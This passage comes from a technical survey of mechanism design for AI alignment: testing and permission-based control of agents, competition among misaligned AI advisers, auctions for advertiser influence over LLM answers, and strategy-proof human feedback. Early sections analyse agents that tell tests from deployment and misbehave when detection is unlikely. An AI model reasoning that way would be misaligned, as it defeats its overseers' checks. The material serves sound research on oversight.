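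Chen and colleagues also show that, with commitment, enough tests still screen agents almost perfectly even if the agent has partial clues about whether a task is real. Some current models do have such clues, since they can distinguish tests from deployment well above chance, according to research that Bergemann and colleagues cite. Another limitation is that aligned agents in the model never make mistakes. If they failed 5% of tests by accident, a rule that required ten passes out of ten would reject about 40% of aligned agents.

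Fudenberg and Liang see testing as a complement to their approach, which limits what the AI can influence. A designer could use tests to catch most misaligned agents and then limit the information and discretion of those that pass.

### Rules that extend over time

A designer who can't pay an agent may still be able to influence it by changing what it is allowed to do later. Tian extends the framework of Bergemann and colleagues to many periods, in which an agent's aims and abilities can change and the designer may see only the results of its actions. Tian separates what an agent is able to do from what it is authorised to do. In each period, the agent chooses among the actions that meet both conditions, and the results can change what it is authorised to do later.

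Suppose an agent gains 0.3 a period from honest work, values each period at 90% of the one before, and could gain an extra 1 now by misbehaving. Its future work is worth 0.9 × 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 2.7 to it. If it would lose all of that when detected, it behaves well as long as the chance of detection is at least 1/2.7, or about 37%. If misbehaving gained it an extra 5, even certain detection wouldn't deter it. Future permissions are therefore a limited reward, unlike the rewards in the static theory.

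Tian proves a revelation principle for this setting too. The designer must check for each period that honesty and obedience are best for the agent, given what it expects later. The designer must again judge a false report together with the best action the agent could take after it. Rewards can now cost money, so it also matters how much the designer must pay an agent to reveal what it knows.

In one worked case, the agent's type drifts back towards an average over time. The designer initially restricts the agent because of what the agent knows about itself, and this part of the restriction shrinks by a constant factor each period. If the factor is one half, an eighth of it remains after three periods. This gives some support to granting AI agents autonomy in stages. But the restrictions needed to prevent hidden misbehaviour may not shrink in the same way, so it may not be best to loosen the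 overall restrictions steadily.

Better monitoring never hurts the designer in Tian's model, because the designer can always commit to ignoring part of the evidence. But putting all the evidence on the record can hurt, because the record determines the agent's later permissions and so changes what the agent gains by misbehaving now.

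## Competition among misaligned advisers

A designer who controls several agents' rewards can use one agent's bias to counter another's. Someone who consults several companies' models can't set their rewards, and can only choose which models to ask and which to believe. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the advisers are misaligned in sufficiently different ways, competition among them can give a user nearly what one perfectly aligned adviser would, even if every adviser is badly misaligned.

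### Biases that cancel in the average

Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a in state y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the payoff of provider i, the company behind one of k advisers. The condition is that there are non-negative weights w₁, …, w_k that sum to one, a constant c and a small error ε such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. The *convex hull* of the providers' payoffs is the set of all their weighted averages. The user's payoff must lie within ε of this set, apart from a constant, but no single provider's payoff has to be close to it.

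Collina and colleagues' main example is a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug companies. Suppose half of the patients need drug A and half need drug B. The doctor's payoff is 1 for prescribing the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Each adviser's payoff is the doctor's payoff, plus 2 whenever the doctor prescribes its company's drug.

| Prescription | Doctor | Company A's adviser | Company B's adviser | Average of the advisers |
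|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, patient needs A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B, patient needs A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A, patient needs B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B, patient needs B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The last column is always the doctor's payoff plus 1, so the condition holds exactly (ε = 0). Yet either adviser alone would be useless: Company A's adviser, for example, would recommend drug A for every patient, and the doctor would be right half the time, the same as with no advice.

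### The game and its three results

Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its model replies at each point in a conversation. The user sees the rules, then decides how to question the models and how to act on their answers. She might ask them all the same question, or show the best answer to the other models and ask for criticism. All the models have the same information, and each provider cares about what the user finally does, whichever model she listened to.

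The proof considers what happens if a provider switches to the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use. Suppose that in some equilibrium the doctor is right only 80% of the time and prescribes drug A in a share s of cases. The advisers then get 0.8 + 2s and 0.8 + 2(1 − s), a total of 3.6. If either switched to full honesty, each would get 1 + 1 = 2. At least one adviser gets 1.8 or less in the supposed equilibrium and would gain by switching, so it can't be an equilibrium. With an imperfect fit, the same argument shows that the user's payoff is at most 2ε below what an aligned adviser would give her.

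Adding up the gains in this way works only if the switch has the same effect whichever adviser makes it. The first result assumes that one aligned adviser could lead the user to exactly the action she would choose with everyone's information, so she takes that action whichever adviser switches. This assumption holds if the messages are rich enough for a model to reveal everything it knows.

The providers must also respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a prosecutor and a defence lawyer advise a judge, and the two lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the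 guilty ones. The judge then gets 5/3 on average, the same as from convicting everyone without advice. Full information would give the judge 2.

In the second result, an aligned adviser may bring the user only close to the right estimates. A small difference in what she learns could then flip her decision, so it might matter which provider switched. To prevent this, the user reports her honest estimate of each action's payoff in every round and then uses *quantal response*, choosing better actions more often but not always. She chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × its estimated payoff). With λ = 10 and estimates of 0.6 and 0.4, she picks the better action 88% of the time and loses 0.024 on average, but small errors no longer change her behaviour abruptly.

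This proof assumes that the user's information and the model's are *substitutes*, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. Otherwise, the user and the model could agree on an estimate that leaves out much of what they jointly know. The guarantee also requires impractically long conversations. With two actions and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 120 trillion rounds to bring the bound on the user's estimation error down to 0.1. Real conversations may do far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

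In the third result, the user evaluates all the models and uses only the one with the highest expected payoff for her. She would choose a provider that switched to the aligned rule, and the outcome would be the same whichever provider switched. The result requires no further assumption about information, but the user must be able to judge each model's value correctly, and the provider must not change the model afterwards.

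*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) presents an earlier, similar result for a model in which the user also chooses a single adviser. She gets the full value of the information whenever advisers are even slightly uncertain about each other's preferences. According to Collina and colleagues, that result relies on each adviser having some chance of being perfectly aligned, which the convex hull condition doesn't require.

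### What the experiments tested

Collina and colleagues first tested whether a mixture of models can match a user better than any single model can. For ethics, they had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset in the role of an everyday person who trusts intuition, and used the scores as a proxy for the user's payoff. GPT-4.1 then rephrased the prompt 100 times, and each version produced one "misaligned" adviser. For films, they used the average human rating of each film in MovieLens and 100 versions of a prompt describing a typical viewer.

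With all 100 advisers, the best non-negative combination had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser's for ethics and 75% lower for films. The typical error was therefore about 31% lower for ethics and 50% lower for films. These combinations used only about 18 of the advisers for ethics and 26 for films. A simple average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single adviser.

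That last finding counts against one argument for the condition, which is that developers all aim at the user's values and miss at random, so their errors average out. Even if the errors were independent, the formula in Collina and colleagues' appendix requires 254 models to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence, with just two actions and two states. The ethics test also can't reveal flaws that all models share, because one model played both the user and the advisers.

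In a third test, Collina and colleagues used OpinionQA, a dataset of answers by people and nine language models to American opinion surveys. For 50 randomly chosen respondents in each of four survey panels, the best non-negative combination of models again fit the respondents better than the best single model, and the fit generally improved as more models were added. All three tests measure average errors, but the theorems require a limit on the error for every action and state.

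The final experiment simulated the choice of a single adviser, using small tables of payoffs with five or six providers. Each provider began with the rule it would use as a monopolist. Providers that the user had not chosen then took turns offering rules that were better for both themselves and her, until none could. Her payoff never fell below the theoretical limit and in most cases exceeded it, sometimes substantially. It also rose significantly in most cases when a second provider joined the first.

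The theorem rules out a payoff below the limit, so the useful finding is how far her payoff exceeded it. One of the tables used real film ratings, with fans of six genres as the providers. This table contains very little conflict, since following any fan group's favourite would leave the average viewer at most 0.02 worse off on a scale from 0 to 1.

These experiments give some evidence that varied models can jointly represent a person's views. No company competed for real users in any of them, so they give no evidence that commercial providers' incentives cancel out or that competition would make providers honest. Collina and colleagues describe the experiments as simple and stylised.

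### Many users with different values

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends this setting to users who want different things. Each user again picks one provider. Providers either personalise, committing to a separate rule for each user, or offer everybody the same rule, as with a model that anyone can download.

The weaker of their two conditions requires that each provider's payoff split into a separate part for each user, and that each user's payoff be approximately a non-negative combination of the parts that concern that user. With personalised models, every user then does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with an aligned adviser that knows only what all the providers know. If a user were doing badly, some provider would gain by offering that user a better rule without changing anyone else's. The guarantee is weaker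 for a user whom the providers care little about, because small errors in the approximation can then outweigh what a provider gains from serving that user well.

Without personalisation, the same condition can leave all users uninformed. Suppose two users each choose from 20 products, and the same product is right for both. Each user gets 1 for choosing it, 0 for choosing another and 0.1 for declining, so declining is better than guessing, which yields 0.05 on average. Provider 1 earns 1/4 if user 1 chooses the right product and 3/4 if user 2 declines. Provider 2's payoffs are the same with the users swapped. If both providers stay silent, both users decline and each provider earns 3/4. If either provider reveals the right product, both users learn it and each provider earns 1/4. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, and each user gets 0.1 instead of 1.

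With personalised models, provider 1 can tell user 1 the answer and say nothing to user 2, which raises its payoff from 3/4 to 1. Provider 2 tells user 2 and says nothing to user 1. Both users are then informed, and each provider gets 1/4, less than when neither spoke. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result by Thisse and Vives, in which firms that can set a separate price for each customer compete away their profits.

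Providers with a single public rule can still serve everyone under a stronger condition, that each provider's payoff is a non-negative combination of the users' payoffs. Under this condition, a provider that can reveal everything wants to do so. One new user can break this guarantee. In Collina and colleagues' example, a provider stops informing anyone because it wants the new user to stay undecided, and the original user's payoff drops from 1 to 2/3. With personalised models, the original users keep their guarantees.

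They checked both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. As before, the models weren't competing for the groups. More models again improved the fit for the weaker condition, though some groups, such as very conservative respondents, were consistently harder to match. Errors were 30–40% larger for the stronger condition, whose guarantee multiplies them by a factor that depends on how well some model covers each group. For the worst-covered group, this factor was about 7 with the best single model and over 10,000 with the worst. Even with a factor of 7, an error of 0.05 would allow a loss of 2 × 0.05 × 7 = 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two models cut the average factor by orders of magnitude.

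This theory leaves out a drawback of personalisation. The user must know how good each provider's model is for her, and she can learn less from other people's experience if every user gets a different version. An outside auditor would have the same difficulty. A provider with no rivals could also use private messages to exploit each user separately, so the benefit of personalisation depends on competition.

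### When competition hides information

Economists had already found that competition between advisers doesn't always inform the user. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example with two drug companies. Each drug works for a given consumer with probability 0.2, independently of the other. Half of the consumers always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to work. Each company chooses whether to reveal which consumers its drug works for. The table gives the shares of consumers who buy from company 1 and company 2.

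| | Company 2 silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 silent | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| Company 1 reveals | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, so consumers learn nothing. If the companies colluded, both would reveal their information, because the demanding consumers would then start buying. A merger would therefore leave consumers better informed.

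The outcome changes if each company can also reveal the facts about its rival's drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica call an environment *Blackwell-connected* if each adviser, whatever the others do, can alone produce any more informative outcome that they could all produce together. They prove that competition is guaranteed never to leave users with less information than collusion would, whatever the advisers want, if and only if the environment is Blackwell-connected. They add that the result fails if advisers choose their disclosure rules at random.

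General-purpose assistants that draw on the same public information come fairly close to this condition, since any of them can point out the faults of a product that another promotes. Shopping assistants don't come close to it when each holds private data about its own company's products. Collina and colleagues' first model assumes that all providers have the same information. Their extension allows providers to have different information, but its benchmark includes only the information that the providers share.

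Gentzkow and Kamenica place no restriction on what advisers want, but they only compare competition with collusion, and the user could be poorly informed under both. Collina and colleagues restrict the advisers' aims, which lets them prove a guarantee about how well the user does. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no adviser can drown out another with useless messages, which is doubtful for systems that can easily generate large amounts of text.

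Other work mostly favours competition. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) finds that advisers competing for one customer disclose more about their own offers as their number grows, and disclose everything in the limit. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which two competing senders revealed more in total than a single sender did.

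### Debate between AI systems

AI debate is similar to these models but zero-sum. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue about a claim and a human pick the winner. Each system's only goal is to win. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would be the best strategy because a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. In Collina and colleagues' model, the providers instead aim to influence what the user does. There can be many providers, and some of their goals may overlap.

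Unlike debate, the convex hull condition requires the advisers to care about the user, at least collectively. If the two drug companies' advisers cared only about sales, their average payoff would be the same for every prescription and the condition would fail.

Competition would still work in that case if the doctor always used the more accurate adviser. Suppose the current advice is 90% accurate and recommends each drug half the time. Company A could offer advice that is always right for patients who need A and wrong for 10% of the others. That advice would be 95% accurate, so the doctor would switch to it, and A's share of prescriptions would rise to 55%. Company B could then win the doctor back in the same way, and this would stop only when the advice was fully honest. So the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But opposed interests don't guarantee honesty in general. Collina and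 colleagues cite a result by Ravindran and Cui that zero-sum competition reveals everything under a technical condition, but that condition can't hold when there are more states than actions.

### Biases that point the same way

Weights in the convex hull condition can't be negative, so one provider's bias can cancel only if another provider is biased in the opposite direction. In the drug example, cancellation fails if the doctor can also prescribe nothing, because both advisers prefer either drug to no drug. The best possible fit then has an error ε of 0.5, and the permitted loss of 2ε is 1. This is the whole difference between a right and a wrong decision, so the guarantee is vacuous.

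Providers that earn from the same advertisers have this problem. In the purchase example, suppose two platforms both earn a commission of 1 on every sale, whichever one the user consulted. Both can use the rule that recommends 3/7 of the bad matches, in which case the user gains nothing from having a choice. If either platform became honest, the share of users who buy would fall from 60% to 30%, and both platforms would lose money.

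The result reverses if the advertiser pays only the platform that made the recommendation. A platform that recommended slightly fewer bad matches than its rival would then win all the users, and the rival would respond by recommending fewer still, until both were honest. Collina and colleagues' model leaves out this incentive, because its providers gain nothing from being chosen. How the advertiser pays the platforms can matter more than whether the platforms share advertisers.

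Shared training data can make models wrong in the same direction even if their owners' interests differ. If every model overrates one treatment by 0.2, so does every weighted average of the models. The constant c can offset half of this error, which leaves ε = 0.1 and a permitted loss of 0.2. Adding more models with the same flaw doesn't reduce the permitted loss.

Flattery is similar, because if every provider gains when a user feels good, they all lean towards what the user hopes to hear, and only an adviser that prefers to disagree could balance them. A trial period might make this worse if the user ranks advisers by how satisfied she felt, though participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did not prefer the more sycophantic model.

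### Users who can't compare and providers who collude

All three results assume that the user knows how useful each model's rule is. If the doctor picked an adviser at random, each company's adviser would recommend its own drug and the doctor would be right half the time. Even a careful user would find it hard to compare models. Suppose one platform in the purchase example recommends 43% of bad matches and its rival recommends 33%. The rival is worth 0.07 more per decision, but outcomes vary so much that the user would need about 900 decisions with each before the expected gap reached two standard errors. Telling the two apart therefore requires pooled results from many users of the same model.

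Collusion does no harm in the two-company drug example. The advisers' joint payoff is twice the doctor's plus a constant, so they would jointly choose honesty. This result depends on the two companies having equal weight in the joint payoff. Suppose company A sponsors two advisers and company B one, and the bonus is 4. The convex hull condition still holds exactly, with weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so competition still leads to the right prescription every time. Under honest advice, each adviser gets 3. If all three recommended drug A to everyone, A's two advisers would get 4.5 each and B's adviser would get 0.5. The total would rise from 9 to 9.5, so A's advisers could pay B's adviser to agree, and the doctor would be right only half the time.

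Providers might reach a similar outcome without an agreement. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that when advisers disclose in turn, each may stay silent because speaking would provoke the others to reveal something worse for it. Collina and colleagues avoid this by assuming that providers commit once, all at the same time. But companies that update their models every few months can see what their rivals' models reveal and respond with disclosures of their own.

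## Auctions for influence over an AI's answer

A platform with many would-be sponsors can ask them to bid, as search engines do. ChatGPT already carries adverts, and researchers have proposed several ways to auction influence over the answer itself. Search engines auction slots beside the results. The slots exist before the auction starts, the text of each advert is fixed, and advertisers broadly agree on which slots are best, so the platform mainly has to rank the bids.

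A generated answer has no slots until the model writes it, so the advertiser buys a change in wording, such as a mention or a warmer description. The value of that change depends on the rest of the answer. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, list three differences from an auction of items. All bidders get the same answer rather than separate items. An answer can have negative value for an advertiser, for example if it recommends a rival. An advertiser that stays out of the auction can still be harmed by the result.

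### One auction in numbers

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is the standard auction for an outcome that affects several parties. Each bidder reports what every outcome is worth to it. The platform picks the outcome with the highest total value and charges each bidder for the loss its presence causes everyone else. Suppose a model could give three answers, and the platform estimates what each is worth to the user.

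| Answer | User | Advertiser A | Advertiser B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Names A | 7 | 6 | 0 | 13 |
| Names B | 9 | 0 | 3 | 12 |

The platform picks the answer that names A. Without A it would have picked the one that names B, and the user and B would have got 12 between them. They now get 7, so A pays 12 − 7 = 5 and makes a profit of 1.

Neither advertiser gains by lying. A wins with any bid above 5 and pays 5 when it wins, so a different bid would either change nothing or lose A a mention it wants at that price. B would have to bid more than 4 to win, and would then pay 13 − 9 = 4 for a mention worth 3 to it.

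The platform gains 5 and A gains 1, but the user loses 3, getting 7 instead of 10. A's price includes some of the harm to the user, who would have got 9 from the answer naming B, but the platform keeps the money. Incentive compatibility for the bidders makes advertisers reveal what influence is worth to them, but it doesn't protect the user, who isn't a bidder.

Some designs leave the user out of the total. *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2025) and *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both define welfare as the platform's revenue plus the advertisers' gains. Suppose a third advertiser, C, would get 8 from an answer that is useless to the user. This answer has the lowest total of the four if the platform counts the user, but if it doesn't, C's 8 beats A's 6, so C wins and pays 6, and the user loses 10.

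The guarantee of honesty also holds only if bidders act separately. If B stayed out, A would pay 10 − 7 = 3 instead of 5, so A could offer B up to 2 to stay away. Software that bids for advertisers might collude without an explicit deal. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, language models that price goods for sellers set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

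### Selling the next word

Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues proposed the first of these auctions in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. In the token auction, each advertiser supplies its own language model and a single number as its bid. At every step, the platform averages the models' probabilities, weighted by the bids, and uses the result to draw the next token.

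Suppose an airline's model would write "flights" next with probability 0.8 and "beaches" otherwise, while a resort's model would write "flights" with probability 0.2. If the airline bids 3 and the resort bids 1, the bid-weighted average probability of "flights" is (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/4 = 0.65.

The airline pays only when its bid changes the word. The platform draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "flights" if the number is below the mixed probability. If the number is 0.1, "flights" would have appeared without a bid from the airline, so the airline pays nothing. If it is 0.5, the airline needed a bid of 1 to get the word, so it pays 1. Averaged over all draws, the airline pays 0.38 per token.

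Dütting and colleagues require only that a higher bid bring the answer's word probabilities closer to those of the advertiser's own model, and that the advertiser pay more if and only if this happens. They don't assume that advertisers can put a value on every possible sentence. A weighted average of the models' probabilities meets the first condition, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities does not. In their example, two models both give a word a probability of 0.5, and the logarithmic rule raises it to 0.56.

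They also assume that advertisers can't gain by misreporting their models. Soumalias and colleagues object that the auction is easy to manipulate without this assumption. If the airline submitted a model that always wrote "flights", the mixed probability would be (3 + 0.2)/4 = 0.8, which is what the airline wanted. It would pay 0.51 per token instead of 0.38. Soumalias and colleagues also point out that an advertiser could pay for every word of "for the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the auction for the next word, its own name.

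*Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the token-by-token method but awards a single prize, such as a link, when the answer is complete. At each step, advertisers report how much the prize would be worth to them after each possible next token. The platform keeps a running probability that each advertiser will win. It draws one advertiser according to these probabilities and picks the next token from a version of the ad-free model tilted towards that advertiser. Then it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. If advertisers A and B each have a 50% chance of winning, and the chosen token had probability 0.6 under A's version and 0.2 under B's, A's chance rises to 75%. At the end the platform draws the winner, and only the winner pays.

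Each new report must be consistent with the value the advertiser reported one step earlier. An advertiser can't wait for a favourable sentence and then contradict its earlier reports, and Liu and colleagues prove that reporting honestly is its best strategy at every step, whatever the other advertisers do. But advertisers can't realistically calculate these reports, so the platform's model produces them on the advertisers' behalf, and the advertisers have to trust the platform to be honest.

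In simulations with three advertisers in each of three product areas, this auction earned 0.83 per answer. The best alternative, which wrote a full answer for each advertiser and then held a second-price auction, earned 0.75. The new auction also scored highest for quality to the user, at about 66.5. But that score includes how natural and factual the advertising is, and answers that the ad-free model wrote alone got only 53 or 54, so the score can't show whether users would be better off without the adverts.

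*LLM-Auction* (2025) instead trains the model itself to respond to bids and charges winners what they bid. This avoids having to compute payments that make honest bidding optimal, but advertisers then gain by bidding less than their true value. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) extends auctions over generated content from text to images.

### Selling space in a summary

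*Auctions with LLM Summaries* (Dubey, Feng and colleagues, 2024) separates the auction from the writing. Advertisers bid an amount per click to appear in a paragraph that summarises several adverts. The auction gives each advertiser a share of prominence, for example a number of words, and a language model writes a summary to match. A third component predicts how many clicks each share will bring.

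Suppose an advertiser gets 20 words if it bids less than 1 and 40 words if it bids more, and the longer text raises its chance of a click from 5% to 10%. An advertiser that values a click at 2 bids 2 and gets 40 words. Each time the summary appears, it pays 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, which is the expected number of extra clicks times the lowest bid that would have won them. Bidding higher would change nothing, and bidding below 1 would lose clicks worth 0.10 to save 0.05.

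This works only if the model follows its instructions and the click predictions are right on average. If the model sometimes gave the 40-word advertiser a dull description that drew fewer clicks than the 20-word one, a higher bid could bring fewer clicks, and honest bidding might no longer be optimal.

Balseiro and colleagues place fixed adverts at points within a generated text. An airline's advert gets more clicks beside a paragraph on flights than beside one on restaurants, so the platform needs a click estimate for every pairing of advert and position, and must match adverts to positions instead of ranking them. They solve this matching problem exactly for readers who compare all the adverts at once, but only approximately for readers who go through the text in order and stop at the first advert they click.

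In Xu and colleagues' design, the model finishes an ad-free answer, and the platform then inserts labelled adverts between its segments without changing the text of either. Advertisers bid in advance on broad genres such as hotels or airlines, so they never see the user's conversation. If an airline bids 4 for "airlines" and 1 for "hotels", and the platform judges a position to be 70% about airlines and 30% about hotels, the airline's bid there is 3.1. A VCG auction then assigns the positions. With 100,000 simulated advertisers and 100 positions, the auction took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop. Truthful bidding is only approximately optimal, because one genre covers many intentions. A budget airline values a reader who wants a cheap seat far more than one who wants business class, but can make only one bid for both.

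### Selling what the model reads

Many assistants look up documents before they write, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method to retrieve adverts. The platform holds an auction for each segment of the answer, which could be a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. It multiplies each advertiser's bid by the advert's relevance and by a random factor, and the highest score wins. The model then writes the segment around the winning advert.

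Suppose a hotel has a relevance of 0.6 and bids 2 per click, while a restaurant has a relevance of 0.3 and bids 3. If their random factors are 1 and 1.2, their scores are 0.6 × 2 × 1 = 1.2 and 0.3 × 3 × 1.2 = 1.08. The hotel wins and pays the lowest bid that would still have won, 1.08/0.6 = 1.80 per click. Because the random factors don't depend on the bids, every draw is an ordinary second-price auction, so bidding truthfully is optimal. Over many draws, the hotel wins 1.2/(1.2 + 0.9) = 57% of the time.

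The randomness gives every advertiser some chance of appearing, even those with little relevance to the question, and each segment has to carry an advert. In Hajiaghayi and colleagues' tests, separate auctions for each segment earned more, but choosing several adverts at once kept the text closer to the ad-free answer. *LERA* (2026) judges relevance differently, making a rough selection with ordinary retrieval scores and then having a language model assess the adverts that remain.

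### Selling a choice among whole answers

Advertisers care about the finished answer, and *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) had already suggested that they could bid on a finished text instead of on each token. VCG, which seems to suit such bids, requires the platform to find the best of all possible answers, and no platform can search them all. If the platform settles for a good answer instead, VCG may no longer make honest bidding optimal.

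Soumalias and colleagues' mechanism, MOSAIC, works with a sample. The platform generates a set of candidate answers, using a prompt that encourages the model to mention the advertisers. Each advertiser reports what each candidate is worth to it. The platform then draws one candidate y with probability proportional to

[π_ref(y)/π_gen(y)] × exp(R(y)/τ),

where R(y) is the advertisers' total reported value and π_ref and π_gen are the probabilities that the ad-free model and the prompted model would write that answer. The platform sets τ, and a higher τ keeps the answer closer to what the ad-free model would have said.

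For example, suppose there are two candidate answers, and each model is equally likely to write either one. Only one names the sole advertiser, which values the mention at 2. With τ = 1, reporting that value honestly raises the chance of the mention from 50% to 88%, for an average payment of 0.33 and a profit of 1.43. If the advertiser claimed a value of 4, the chance would rise to 98%, but the payment would rise to 0.60 and the profit fall to 1.36. The advertiser pays even without a rival because it is competing with the ad-free answer.

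Under MOSAIC, honesty is optimal for advertisers regardless of the number of candidate answers. In 1,250 test runs with two advertisers each, using 20 candidates produced close to the ideal mix of answers and took about five times as much computation as an ordinary query. MOSAIC can't ensure that every advertiser gains by taking part, since one that dislikes all the candidates may end up with a loss.

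Closeness to the ad-free model is a proxy for the user's interests here. It depends on how likely that model would be to write the answer, which may not reflect how much the answer harms the user. For example, replacing one brand name with another could cost the advertiser very little but harm the user a great deal.

### Protecting the user

The platform could set a floor on answer quality. In the VCG example, suppose it rules out any answer worth less than 8 to the user. That excludes A's answer, so B wins and pays 10 − 9 = 1, and the user gets an answer worth 9. Both advertisers still do best by bidding honestly, because the floor doesn't depend on their bids.

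The floor cuts the platform's revenue from 5 to 1, which gives the platform a reason to overrate its sponsors' answers. If it recorded the answer naming A as worth 8 to the user instead of 7, A would pass the floor and pay 12 − 8 = 4. Someone other than the platform should therefore measure the quality of answers. One resource for this is NaiAD, a set of 58,999 answers containing adverts. According to *LLMAdBench* (2026), it has separate ratings for usefulness to the user and commercial value.

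Counting the user's value twice would also make B the winner in the example, but an advertiser that values its mention highly enough can overcome any such weighting. If A valued its mention at 9 instead of 6, it would win again. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, propose a screen that a high enough bid can also overcome. They add ad-free material to Hajiaghayi and colleagues' auction as a competitor, and an advert can enter only if its bid is at least the value of the ad-free material divided by the advert's relevance.

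In the main test, a user asks what to visit in Hawaii. Under the auction's formula, an airline must bid about 2.70 to be included in the answer and a holiday rental firm about 2.50, so both qualify by bidding 3. A skincare brand is less relevant and needs to bid 3.41, so its bid of 2 is too low. If it bid 3.50, however, the answer could include an advert for skin cream.

Han and Dai report that the version most like the original auction raised revenue per advert from 1.13 to 1.64 but showed 2.15 adverts per answer instead of 3, so total revenue was roughly the same. The answers stayed closer in meaning to ad-free ones, though this measure doesn't distinguish true claims about a hotel from false ones.

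A platform could also compensate the user. If it passed on 3 of the 5 that A pays, the user would be as well off as with the neutral answer, and A and the platform would still gain. Free service is a crude form of compensation, because users who get slightly worse answers receive the same benefit as those who get harmful ones.

Xu and colleagues keep adverts out of the model's own sentences, which avoids the harm of changing the recommendation. Users may still object to the adverts. When Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people in April 2025, 65% called adverts in AI answers unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable, and the most common worry was hidden influence. Labels and floors on paid adverts do not stop sellers from rewriting their web pages so that the model recommends them for free.

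### Raters who exaggerate

People can also try to influence a model before anyone uses it. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, and Dütting and colleagues note that this training assumes the raters are honest. A rater who cares how the model will behave may have reason to lie.

Suppose three raters score how cautious a model should be about medical questions, from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Their true preferences are 4, 5 and 9, so honest scores average 6. The rater who wants 9 can raise the average by reporting 10, and the rater who wants 4 can lower it by reporting 0. If both do this, the average is 5, which is what the middle rater wants, and the other two can't exaggerate any further. The developer gets an average of 5 instead of 6 and is misled about what two of the three raters want.

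A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this definition to raters who answer as if they had different preferences, and defines a weaker version in which a rater can gain at most a small amount ε.

In the example, the median is strategy-proof. It is 5, and the rater who wants 9 can't raise it by saying 10. That rater could move it only by claiming to want less than 5, which would pull the result further from 9. The drawback is that the median ignores how far away the other raters' preferences are. If each rater's loss is the squared distance from their preference, the total loss is 17 at the median and 14 at the average of their true preferences. For any number of raters, the total loss at the median can come close to twice the loss at the average but never exceeds it. If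 the loss is the distance itself, the median minimizes the total loss.

The loss from using the median can be larger when the model has several features. Suppose each of three raters wants a different feature at full strength, 1, and the other two at 0. The median for every feature is 0, so the model has none of them and is at a distance of 1 from each rater's ideal. Averaging would set every feature to one third and reduce the distance to 0.82. All three raters would prefer the average, but averaging would again reward exaggeration.

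These examples assume that raters always prefer results closer to their ideal. Without some such restriction, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies, so a rule without payments or chance that can produce three or more outcomes is strategy-proof only if one person decides everything.

Payments avoid that result, as they do in the auctions. Under VCG, the developer could choose the true average of 6 and charge the rater who wants 9 for pulling the model away from what the other two want. With squared losses, the charge is 4.5. But developers normally pay raters, and charging them would give richer people more influence over the model.

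Having many raters reduces the problem when each acts alone. Among 1,000 raters, one person can move the average by at most 0.01 on this scale. An organised group can move it further. If 100 of the raters each add 3 points to their true score, the average rises by 0.3, but the median doesn't move if their true scores were already above it.

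## Commercial steering: experiments, live adverts, disclosure and law

Advertisers will pay to influence an AI system's answers only if those answers change what people buy. Experiments on shoppers show that the answers can do this, usually without the shopper noticing.

*Steering* means moving a user's choice toward an option that benefits the platform or a sponsor. It is defined by who gains, and an adviser can do it by informing (supplying relevant facts), persuading (arguing for a choice) or deceiving (creating a false belief). For example, a shopping assistant can steer a user without saying anything false by praising the battery of some sponsored headphones and leaving out that a rival pair sounds better. A doctor who talks a reluctant patient into a treatment they need is persuading but not steering, as long as nobody pays the doctor to prefer that treatment.

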